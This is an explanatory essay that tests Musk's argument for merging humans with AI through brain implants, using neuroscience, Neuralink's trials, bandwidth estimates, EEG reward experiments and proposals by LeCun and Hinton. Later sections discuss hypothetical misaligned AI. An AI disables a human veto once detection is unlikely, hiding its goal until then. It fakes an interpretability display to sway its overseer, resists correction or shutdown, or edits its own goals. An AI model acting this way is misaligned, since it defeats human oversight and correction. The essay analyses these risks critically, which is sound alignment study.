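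| Tie | How it holds the cortex | Would the AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| One body and one death | If the body starves, the cortex dies too | No. It runs in a data center and can outlive the user |
| One genome | The genes behind the cortex and the hypothalamus reach the next generation together or not at all | No. A company builds it |
| Reward from birth | Innate circuits send training signals before the cortex has learned anything | Not today. The company trains it first and connects it afterwards |
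| No copying or leaving | Cortical neurons almost never divide after birth and can't live elsewhere | No. It is a set of files that can run in many places at once |
| The drives can act without it | Someone who holds their breath until they faint starts breathing again | Partly. The user can act without the AI, but the AI can also act without the user |

Four of these ties make it hard for the cortex to break away from the drives, but only reward gives it goals. An engineer could therefore copy some of the ties without making an AI that serves its user. If a company programmed each AI to shut down permanently when its user died, an AI with its own goals would have a reason to keep the user alive, perhaps sedated in a hospital bed, but no new reason to do what the user wanted.

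Conflict can arise even within a shared body. A fetus usually dies if its mother does, but the biologist David Haig argued in 1993 that the two compete over food because the fetus has only half of her genes. The placenta releases hormones that make the mother's insulin less effective, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus than is best for her. A tumor is even more closely tied to the patient, since it shares the patient's body and nearly the same genome, and normally dies with the patient. But its cells can copy themselves, and those that copy fastest take over even if they harm the patient. One facial cancer of Tasmanian devils spreads to new hosts when the animals bite each other, and it has outlived the devil it started in by decades.

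Neither case involves intelligence, so they are weak evidence of what an intelligent system would do. But they suggest that the genome and the bar on copying help keep a body's parts working together, and an AI would lack both.

The shared body may also limit how fast the cortex can run. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that evolution could not design a brain first and attach a body later. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms stayed much the same. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may set the pace, since the proteins that make them contract barely differ between mammals and the brain's commands have to arrive in time. If he is right, the cortex could not have run a thousand times faster than the rest of the animal, but an AI would not have this limit because it has no muscles.

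The last tie looks the most promising for Musk's argument, because a person could presumably switch off an implant, much as sleep shuts down the cortex. But the cortex can act on the world almost only through older motor centers, whereas an AI on a company's servers could send emails or move money without any signal passing through the user's head. Switching off the implant would cut the link but leave the AI running.

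Human likes and dislikes already influence AI through reward, because companies train it partly on people's ratings of its answers. But most of those ratings come from people other than the user, and most of the training is over before the user connects. An implant would have to add something from the user's own drives that today's AI doesn't get.

### What implants connect in late 2026

Neuralink announced in November 2026 that more than 30 people had received its implant, which remains experimental. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which Neuralink calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late stage at which a company tries to show that a device is safe and effective enough to sell. People with ALS,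 a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible for the trial.

The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, which sends commands for movement. The threads carried more than 1,000 electrodes, according to Kantrowitz (2024). Software turns the activity they pick up into cursor movements and clicks. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that August, Musk said that only 10 to 15 percent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, and that about 400 of the second recipient's were.

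Even so, Arbaugh had roughly doubled the world record for controlling a cursor by thought, at about 8 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, and less than 0.5 for a device that needs no surgery. The tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An implant can let a paralyzed person control a cursor about as well as other people do with a mouse. That is a great deal for that person, but it is not yet a new kind of connection to a computer.

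Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial for controlling computers and robotic arms and another for decoding words from the brain activity of people who can barely speak. A planned third trial would test a device that sends signals into the brain, stimulating the visual cortex to restore some vision. So far, Neuralink has announced the device's use only in a blind cat called Kaya.

Arbaugh can use his implant to move a cursor to a chat window and click on it, and the answer appears on his screen as it would on anyone's. Ashlee Vance, a journalist who has followed the company since 2018, calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg. In *The Merge*, Vance overstates what the implant does when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while others reach it through chat windows.

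None of Neuralink's trials is designed to carry a drive to an AI. Neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys fire differently when the animal expects a reward, so recordings from people may contain some trace of a drive. But the software decodes intended movements, which come after the brain has settled what it wants. A person moving a cursor to a cake recipe sends the same kind of signal as one moving it to a tax form.

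The closest thing to a drive signal comes from a different kind of implant. In 2022 Casey Halpern and colleagues reported on two people with binge eating disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in wanting. When the device detected a pattern of activity associated with craving, it delivered a pulse of current to interrupt it. Over six months both patients had fewer episodes of losing control over their eating. So a machine can read something like a drive from the human brain, but this one used the signal to work against the drive, as the patients wished. Premise 4 has to rule out that use if the AI's service is to reach the drives.

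### Why Musk thinks bandwidth decides the matter

Musk's reason for wanting an implant is bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries per second. His reasoning, as he gave it to Wait But Why, runs roughly like this:

1. People communicate very slowly, for instance with two thumbs on a phone.
2. An AI gains little from such a slow partner, so it carries on by itself.
3. An AI that works by itself is "other", and may have goals that conflict with human interests.
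4. A much faster link would integrate the AI so tightly that it would feel like part of the person.
5. An AI that is part of the person would not turn on them.

By 2024 Elon Musk was comparing communication between an AI and a human to "talking to a tree", assuming the AI could communicate at terabits per second. He expected Neuralink to pass 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps reach a megabit per second in about five years.

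The argument's weak point is between its second and third steps. An AI gets its goals from its training, however slowly its user's messages arrive later. In niplav's view, "merging" only means doing through an implant, faster, what people can already do at a keyboard. If nothing they can do at a keyboard gives the AI their goals, doing it faster won't either.

A faster link could still help people supervise an AI. niplav allows that someone with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and stop a bad plan before the AI acts on it. This seems to be the best case for Musk's reply to Urban that more bandwidth is at least "directionally correct". If people are losing control because they can't keep up, a faster link would help, even if an AI that keeps improving soon cancels the gain.

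If an AI already has goals that conflict with human ones, the same link could make things worse. An implant that can write to the brain gives the AI a way to influence the person who is supposed to supervise it. niplav notes that people have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but evolution did not prepare the brain for tampering with its neurons. A read-only link would avoid this danger, but the AI would still learn a lot about human psychology from it, and the person would still have to take in the AI's answers through their eyes and ears.

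Musk asked Urban why anyone would go in any direction other than implants, but niplav thinks work on interpreting neural networks, which helps whether or not anyone has an implant, is probably a better use of effort.

### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument also assumes that the brain has much more to send than fingers can transmit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. It estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, so 10 bits can identify one possibility among 1,024.

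Their simplest example is an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Zheng and Meister test Musk's belief that the fingers are the bottleneck by looking at people who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. In one world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube can be in about 2<sup>65</sup> positions, so they took in about 65 bits in that time, or about 12 bits per second. If hands were the main limit, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it. Champions who memorize a shuffled deck of cards also take in fewer than 20 bits per second.

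Other activities reach higher rates. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, and reading 28 to 45. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the ceiling for a wide range of tasks at 50, although his company, Paradromics, makes implants and would presumably benefit from a higher ceiling.

Zheng and Meister's method also allows a comparison with a language model, an AI that produces text. Such a model writes in tokens, pieces of words that average about four characters in English. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed, it writes about 400 characters a second, or roughly 400 bits a second at 1 bit per character.

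| Source | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Expert typist | 10 |
| Person speaking | 39 |
| Person reading | 28 to 45 |
| One language model | 400 |
| 1,000 copies of the model | 400,000 |

The model writes 40 times as fast as the typist. If an implant let the typist send words as fast as people speak, the model would still be about 10 times as fast, and running four copies of it would bring the gap back to about 40 times. The model also writes about ten times faster than people read, so sending it instructions more quickly would not help them check its work.

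At 1 bit per character, the megabit per second that Musk forecasts would be 200,000 words, or about two novels, every second. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling of having far more to express. A person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, but feels able to do them all.

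Musk told Fridman that much of the brain's work goes into compressing concepts into a few words, which the listener has to unpack. An implant might send the concept whole. Jiang replies that a short sentence can convey so much partly because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation, so the full idea may not exist anywhere in a form that could be sent. But Jiang accepts that nobody has measured whether people have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings, because every estimate so far comes from behavior.

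The figure also covers only what people do deliberately. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. If each of the 400 working electrodes in Neuralink's second recipient picked up one neuron, the implant would collect about 4,000 bits per second, while moving a cursor needs perhaps 10.

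A high-bandwidth implant could still be useful because it could carry a great deal of information about what the brain is doing, including signals related to hunger or fear if engineers put the electrodes in the right places, but this would be different from letting people say more.

Musk's comparison suggests that people may not need much bandwidth to govern an AI, since the drives govern the cortex with very crude signals and train it as it develops. Similarly, a taxi passenger can direct a driver across a city with an address and perhaps one "stop here". Ten bits per second would be plenty for an AI already disposed to do what its user asked.

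### Feeling that the AI is oneself

An AI could feel like part of a person without being on that person's side, but Musk's fourth and fifth steps treat the two as the same. In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid people's left hands from view and stroked them with a brush while stroking a rubber hand that the people could see. Many came to feel that the rubber hand was their own, though they could not move it. Even more often, people control things that don't feel like part of them, as when a crane driver places a steel beam to within a few centimeters.

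One of Urban's examples counts against Musk's argument. He imagines someone who disagrees with their AI about a work strategy and feels they are arguing with themselves, as they do when they want both to work and to put it off. But people often lose that argument. A craving feels fully part of them, yet they can't dismiss it at will.

If the AI had goals of its own, the feeling of ownership would make them harder to notice. Urban worries that hackers could use an implant to change someone's vote without the person suspecting it. An AI, or the company that runs it, could do the same. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, asks what people will surrender when companies become intermediaries between their minds and machines. One answer is the ability to tell where an idea came from. People can distrust a chatbot's advice because they know where it comes from,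 but they would find it much harder to distrust an idea that seemed to be their own.

According to Jiang, control would instead require a person to select, recognize and authorize a neural signal before it counts as something they have expressed. People constantly prepare words they never say and movements they cancel, and an implant might detect them all. A speech implant already has to distinguish what its user is trying to say from words the user is reading silently or holding back. As implants record more, they will pick up more signals that the user hasn't approved. Approval takes deliberate attention, so requiring it brings back something like the limit of 10 bits per second.

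This puts Musk's two aims in conflict. To make the AI feel like part of the person, the link should act on a thought at once, but it has to wait for approval if the person is to govern the AI. Someone who gets an angry message might spend a second composing a savage reply in their head before deciding not to send it. A link fast enough to feel like their own mind could have sent the reply by then.

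## Proposals to build AI that answers to human drives

An AI could learn from signals in a user's brain, such as the second thought that stops someone from sending an angry reply. If an implant or a headset detected that the user disliked what the AI had just done, engineers could use that reaction as a reward signal. Part of the AI's goals would then come from the user's brain, which a fast link between the brain and the AI would not achieve alone.

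In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three possible uses of brain-computer interfaces. They might enhance human intelligence, merge people with AI, as Musk hopes, or help with alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. Long thought that enhancement and merging would require devices that write to the brain as well as read it, and probably breakthroughs in surgery and materials. For alignment, reading the brain might be enough, perhaps with equipment worn on the head. A recording of brain activity could show how someone felt about an AI's answer in more detail than a yes or no, although Long left open whether it would work better than asking for a score from 1 to 10.

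### Brain signals as a reward

When people watch a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within about half a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this error-related potential through electrodes on the scalp, without the person pressing or saying anything. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used it to train a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot arm. Each of the 12 volunteers knew where the target was, but the device had no information about its location and began by moving at random. After every move, software checked the volunteer's brain activity for an error potential and used the result as a reward.

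The software was right about three-quarters of the time, which was enough because its mistakes tended to cancel out. Suppose a move scores +1 when the software detects no error and −1 when it detects one, and the software is right 74 percent of the time. A move towards the target then scores 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 on average, and a move away from it scores −0.48. A device that tries each move several times can learn which moves lead towards the target. The devices also learned to reach targets in directions the team had not trained the software on.

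Newer projects have tried the idea on harder tasks. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error potentials to train a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain responses of people driving in a simulator as the car ahead braked without warning. The team then trained a network to predict those responses from images of the road, so that a self-driving car could learn from the predictions without anybody wearing electrodes.

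Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, decoded whether people were satisfied with an AI-generated picture. If they seemed dissatisfied, the system rewrote its prompt and tried again. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used a headset that tracks blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light to record people watching or steering a robot. They used the recordings to help train a simulated robot.

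| Work | People | How well the software read the signal | What the signal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues | 12 | 72.5 to 74.3 percent correct | Devices reached about 12 targets in 100 moves, against about 2 at random |
| Kim | 12 | Mostly 70 to 90 percent correct | The arm succeeded 39 percent of the time, against 0 with a basic reward and 54 with a detailed hand-written one |
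| Zhuang and colleagues | 20 | 82 percent correct, from images alone | The braking score rose from 16 to 79 out of 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 81 percent correct | Satisfactory pictures from one image generator rose from 65 to 92 percent |
| Santaniello and colleagues | 21 | F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.67 to 0.72 | No gain as a reward, but faster learning when it adjusted the robot's estimates of each action's value |

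The 2015 experiment is still the clearest evidence that a machine can learn from a person's own judgment, because only the volunteer knew the goal. Kim replayed recordings of people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment and never saw the simulated arm, so the software presumably had to decide which of the arm's moves were mistakes before it could pick a brain response to match. Santaniello and colleagues trained their software to reproduce a computer's verdict on each move, and they concede that the participant may have judged the move differently. The benefit shrank when they added errors to the software's output, so the output did matter, but both robots may mostly have learned the engineers' idea of a good move.

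Engineers also have to decide how much the signal should count. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this formula:

total reward = task reward + w(0.5 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability that an observer would see the latest move as an error, and w is the weight of the brain signal. The simulated arm succeeded 22 percent of the time with no brain signal, 37 percent with w at 0.3, and 14 percent with w at 0.5. The team suspects that a heavy weight made the arm too cautious. The formula may have encouraged this, because every step with p below 0.5 earns a little reward even if the arm gets no closer to finishing. But the results varied widely between runs, and in Kim's thesis, the heaviest weight tried worked best.

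The meaning of some of these signals is also unclear. Zhuang and colleagues measured the P3, a peak that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected and grows with mental effort. Their car lost reward in scenes likely to produce a strong P3, so it learned to avoid whatever would startle a driver. That makes sense in emergency braking, where the surprising event is also dangerous, but good news can surprise people too. The car did better than one trained on ordinary human comparisons of video clips, which scored 66, but the scores varied too much over five training runs to conclude much from the difference.

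Most people could signal satisfaction better by pressing a button. Zhang and colleagues trained their software to recognize satisfaction from participants' button presses, so it can at best match the button. Their intended users are people with ALS or similar conditions, who may be unable to press one. Their comparison also favored the brain signal, because it set the final picture against the first attempt, and some of the improvement may have come from trying again. Implicit feedback can also come from sources that are easier to record than the brain. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 people reading a language model's answers. Adding these data raised a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent.

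*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of feedback. Professional raters who already judge AI answers would wear EEG headsets, and each rating would be weighted by how confident the rater's brain activity suggested they were. This seems a sensible, modest use of EEG, because the rater still gives a deliberate verdict.

All these methods borrow from neuroscience the idea that a learner can improve by following a simple signal of better or worse. But the signals mostly reflect tasks that experimenters set, such as reaching a target, rather than drives such as hunger or loneliness. Engineers would have to invent a way to read drives from deep in the brain and to work out which of an AI's many actions a person was reacting to. They would also need another signal for mistakes the person doesn't notice, such as a harmful clause in an unread part of a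 contract, because an error potential appears only when the person sees the error.

AI may also reach human level before the hardware is ready. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports this worry among 16 specialists, who listed six ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, including using brain signals as a reward.

### Drives built into the machine

Instead of reading the brain, engineers could build an artificial version of its steering subsystem, the mostly innate part that trains the rest. Byrnes hopes to use this approach to give AI human-like social drives, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues for it in Asterisk. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered how to structure a learning system and make it learn from errors, but have neglected the signals that determine what it learns. Rewards for survival and reproduction alone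 would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals evolved many intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration.

An AI built on this plan would have a general learner and a small, fixed program that issues rewards. Something like Byrnes's thought assessors would sit between them and learn to predict how the fixed program will react. To find out what the program should reward, Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Neuroscientists might then discover which simple signals an animal needs to develop something like friendliness.

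Research on voles suggests that this will be hard. Unlike most other voles, prairie voles form lasting pairs, and for decades neuroscientists attributed much of the difference to receptors for the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 Devanand Manoli and colleagues produced prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the animals still formed pairs.

Marblestone calls the plan speculative and concedes that Byrnes's theory may have little relevance to AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design. He also concedes that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. A commenter on the forum post about neural integration added that the plan would only move the alignment problem into the steering part, whose crude initial goals might not develop into concern for others. Human social drives include envy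 and the desire for status as well as kindness, so designers would have to decide which to copy and hope that those worked without the rest.

This plan also differs from Musk's in that the AI would have its own drives, though they would resemble human ones. A friend with normal social drives may help someone move house, but she doesn't get hungry when they do, and she may go home for dinner before the move is finished. For the AI to serve its user's drives, its designers would have to make those drives matter to it more than they matter to most friends.

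Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes setting an AI's objectives more directly. In his "objective-driven AI" design, the system predicts the results of possible actions and checks them against the goals people have given it and a set of permanent guardrails. It then carries out the plan that scores best. According to The Decoder, his guardrails include subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares them to the instincts and drives of animals.

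The guardrails would apply whenever the system chose a plan, not only during training, so in principle they would keep it from acting on a bad habit picked up in training. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta tested the planning part on real robot arms. The objective was to match a picture of the goal, which is much easier to specify than empathy, and the planner selected the movements whose predicted result came closest to the picture.

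Even the rule about the knife depends on learned concepts, because the system would have to learn from data to recognize a knife, a person and what counts as near. If it mistook a child in a costume for a toy, it would swing its arm even though the rule itself hadn't changed. LeCun would therefore have to invent something that, like Byrnes's assessors, connects fixed rules to learned concepts. For empathy, he would also need a rule that nobody knows how to write.

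### AI mothers

LeCun described these guardrails in response to Hinton's proposal that developers give AI maternal instincts. According to Fortune, Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that an intelligent AI agent will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore didn't expect people to succeed in keeping such systems submissive, and wanted the systems to care about people instead.

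A superintelligence might be able to remove its maternal instinct. Hinton, quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, answers that most of these AI mothers would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". This is a good argument. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child, because she would judge the pill by the love she has now. But an AI with a slightly wrong version of the instinct would protect it for the same reason. If it cared about keeping people safe but not about what they wanted, it would refuse to be corrected on that point.

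In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group reported that certain neurons at the front of the mouse hypothalamus promote parental behavior. When the team activated these neurons in males that would normally attack pups, the males groomed them instead. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's idea into a research program. Hinton said he did not know how to build the instinct, according to Entrepreneur.

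Real maternal care is also less reliable than the proposal suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that mothers in many species, including humans, may abandon or neglect infants when food or help is scarce. Evolution favored care that tended to spread the mother's genes, which sometimes meant saving her effort for a later child. Engineers could try to give AI an instinct to care unconditionally, but no mother has that instinct, so they would be inventing it.

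A critic at TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that carers sacrifice themselves. The name could change without affecting the mechanism, since fathers and adoptive parents also get up at night for babies. But the objection about self-sacrifice also applies to the substance of the proposal, because Hinton needs an AI that puts people's interests above its own indefinitely, while parents usually expect their children to need them less over time.

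LeCun said that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own design. Both think designers should build the motives in, but LeCun wants the AI to be subservient, and Hinton thinks submission will fail. TechCentral.ie reports that Hinton preferred AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". His proposal therefore gives up people's power to correct the AI, which is half of subordination. People would benefit from the AI's care, and their distress might influence it, but the AI would make the final decision.

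### A go-between modeled on the anterior cingulate

Another proposal would change the interface between the AI and the user while leaving the AI's motives alone. Tomer Barak, who advises a brain research center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, argues in *Do We Still Need Scientists?* (2026) that a chat window only passes messages back and forth, whereas the anterior cingulate, the front part of the brain's cingulate cortex, actively mediates between emotion and reasoning. In his account, this region detects conflicts between the two, keeps them open, learns from how earlier conflicts turned out, and influences both sides.

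An interface that worked like this would record the user's values and past opinions, and point out where the AI's answer differed from them. It would also track how reliable the AI had been on each subject, since AI can sound equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong. It would add delays when a lot was at stake, and give the user's intuition more weight if the user had correctly overruled the AI on a similar question before. Barak acknowledges that nobody has built all of this, though record-keeping and delays need no new neuroscience.

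The forum post on neural integration builds on Barak's essay. It describes the anterior cingulate and part of the insula as, in effect, the brain's alignment mechanism, and argues that AI needs a counterpart. It says companies add values to an AI afterward instead of building them in as the brain does, with results that resemble the poor decisions of people with ventromedial damage. This contrast is overdrawn, because training on human ratings changes connections throughout a network rather than only filtering its output. But that training does come late, after most of the network's learning.

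The neuroscientific evidence for the proposal is mixed. Researchers usually trace error-related potentials to the anterior cingulate or the cortex around it, so this area seems to register when something has gone wrong. The robot experiments may already have used its signals. But neuroscientists disagree about whether it detects conflict, estimates how much effort a task deserves or does something else. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested four people with damage to the region on tasks with conflicting cues. The patients adjusted to the conflict about as well as healthy people did. The result is tentative because there were so few patients, but it suggests that the brain may not rely on a single go-between.

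The commenter who noted that the cortex and the drives share a body was objecting specifically to Barak's analysis. The anterior cingulate starves along with everything it connects, so it gains nothing by favoring one side at the body's expense. A software go-between would have no such stake, and neither would the AI it monitored. The go-between would also have to recognize when a very capable AI was misleading the user, so it would probably be an advanced AI itself. Engineers would then have to align it too, and if the company that sold the AI also supplied the go-between, the user might never learn which disagreements the go-between had not reported.

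## Whether a far more capable layer would stay subordinate

Human drives have never governed anything that could rewrite them. Premise 3 is right that the cortex is far more capable than the hypothalamus, which can't process something like a mortgage. But for nearly all of history, people could only work around their drives, for example by fasting or avoiding temptation. Drugs can now reduce appetite, but only while people take them, and nobody can simply decide to enjoy being lonely.

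An AI might not have this limit. Its goals depend on numbers stored in files, which a capable enough system could edit if it got access to them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI models already contribute to the development of their successors, so a system could also influence the goals of whatever replaces it. The cortex serves something that understands much less than it does, but it isn't a precedent for a system that could redesign what it serves at will. The few precedents for changing the drives themselves, such as appetite drugs, don't support Musk's argument.

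### A reason to remove the person

niplav, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of AI risk, argues that an AI with other goals would try to get rid of the human joined to it. Suppose the person can veto the AI's plans. Whatever the AI is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve more of it without the veto. It doesn't have to dislike the person or care about power for its own sake. niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI already had the right goals or was not a maximizer, meaning a system that always takes the action with the best expected result.

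niplav assumes maximizers because nobody has yet given a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an AI can achieve 95 percent of its goal with the veto in place and 97 percent without it. A maximizer would disable the veto to gain the extra two points, but a system that was content with anything above 90 would have no reason to.

Even a maximizer might leave the veto alone if it could get caught. Suppose people who caught it would shut it down, so that it achieved nothing. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, disabling the veto is worth 0.9 × 97 = 87.3 on average, which is less than the 95 it gets by leaving the veto in place. Disabling the veto becomes the better choice once the chance falls below about 2 percent. An AI could therefore cooperate for years with someone who was able to catch it, and stop once it became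 good enough at hiding. Its earlier behavior would give no warning, because it would have had the same goal all along.

The AI could also leave the person in place and influence their judgment. niplav imagines someone who inspects an AI with software that displays its inner workings. If the AI understood both the software and human psychology, it might change its own connections so that the display suggested it was suffering from a lack of freedom. The person could still veto the AI but might no longer want to.

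niplav's argument doesn't apply to a cortex that, as Byrnes describes it, starts with no goals of its own. It does apply to an AI that a company has trained before connecting it to anyone.

### The person as bottleneck

Even if the AI never tried to remove the person, other people might. Once an AI is better than its user at most of the skills a job requires, niplav argues, the user replaces the AI as the bottleneck, because they think more slowly and the AI has to translate unfamiliar ideas into ones they can grasp. An AI working alone could then outcompete the pair, which would give an employer a reason to remove the person from the job.

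Some evidence suggests that people can make an AI's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, it analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in those that involved creating content. The experiments predate today's models, but that pattern is roughly what the bottleneck argument predicts.

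Medical diagnosis is a counterexample. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

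This advantage can disappear as the AI improves. Suppose two doctors and an AI vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 89.6 percent of the time, so the vote is more accurate than any one of them. If the AI improves to 99 percent and the doctors don't, the majority is right only 95.7 percent of the time, and patients would do better to trust the AI alone. Weighting the votes by accuracy would solve the problem, but the AI would then override the doctors even when both disagreed with it.

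The cortex could never do without the limbic system in this way, because it dies if the body starves. The drives also don't slow the cortex much because, on Byrnes's account, they respond to each thought as it occurs without having to understand it first.

An AI could avoid the bottleneck in a similar way if people set its goals in advance and let it work without asking for approval, but they would lose many of their chances to correct it. The competition would also continue, since an AI that had to put effort into its user's comfort might lose to one that put all its effort into winning.

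### Choosing by a noisy score

An AI whose only goal was to satisfy its user's drives would still have to work from some signal of what satisfies them, and any such signal contains errors. The more options the AI considers, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of an error.

Suppose an AI plans someone's weekends. It imagines many possible weekends, estimates from the person's brain signals how satisfying each would be, and chooses the one with the highest score:

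score = true value + error

We assume that the true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a weekend chosen at random is worth 0 on average. We also assume for now that the errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

If the score had no errors, the best of 10 options would have an average value of 1.54, according to a table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.9 for the best of 10,000.

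With the errors included, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score among 10 options averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any score, and the winning weekend is worth about 1.1. With 10,000 options it is worth about 2.7, so the person still benefits from a wider search despite getting only half the winning score.

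Now suppose most errors are modest but a few are enormous. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The table uses the Cauchy distribution, an extreme example with a central hump like the normal distribution's, but which produces huge values far more often.

| Number of options | Winning score, normal error | True value, normal error | Winning score, heavy-tailed error (median) | True value, heavy-tailed error |
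|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4,600 | 0.0006 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, picking the highest-scoring of 10 weekends still helps a little, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 is about as good as choosing at random. True values above 5 almost never occur, so a winning score of 4,600 nearly always comes from a giant error and is almost no guide to how good the weekend is.

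*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields options no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, demanding ever higher scores raises the true value without limit.

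Developers often try to limit such errors by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior. Kwa and his co-authors showed that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. If one reply in every thousand is mistakenly scored at a million, the model's average score rises by about a thousand, even though the other 999 replies are the same as before.

They also examined two reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an AI's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models but provides little evidence about the errors in a signal from someone's brain.

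The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the weakest part of this mathematics. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a less technical account of the same results, pointed out that a measure can be reliable in ordinary circumstances and fail completely in others. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of smiling dummies. According to the post itself, heavy selection can produce something worse than a random choice if errors aren't independent of true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

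One remedy is to search less hard for the highest score. If the AI in the example chose at random among the weekends that scored above 1.5, the average true value would be about 0.5 even with heavy-tailed errors, however many options it considered. Neurons can fire only so fast, so brain signals have a ceiling, which rules out scores in the thousands. But the AI still couldn't tell from the scores which of the options that reach the ceiling are good. Addictive drugs push such signals very high, and an AI with a good model of the brain might find other ways to do so.

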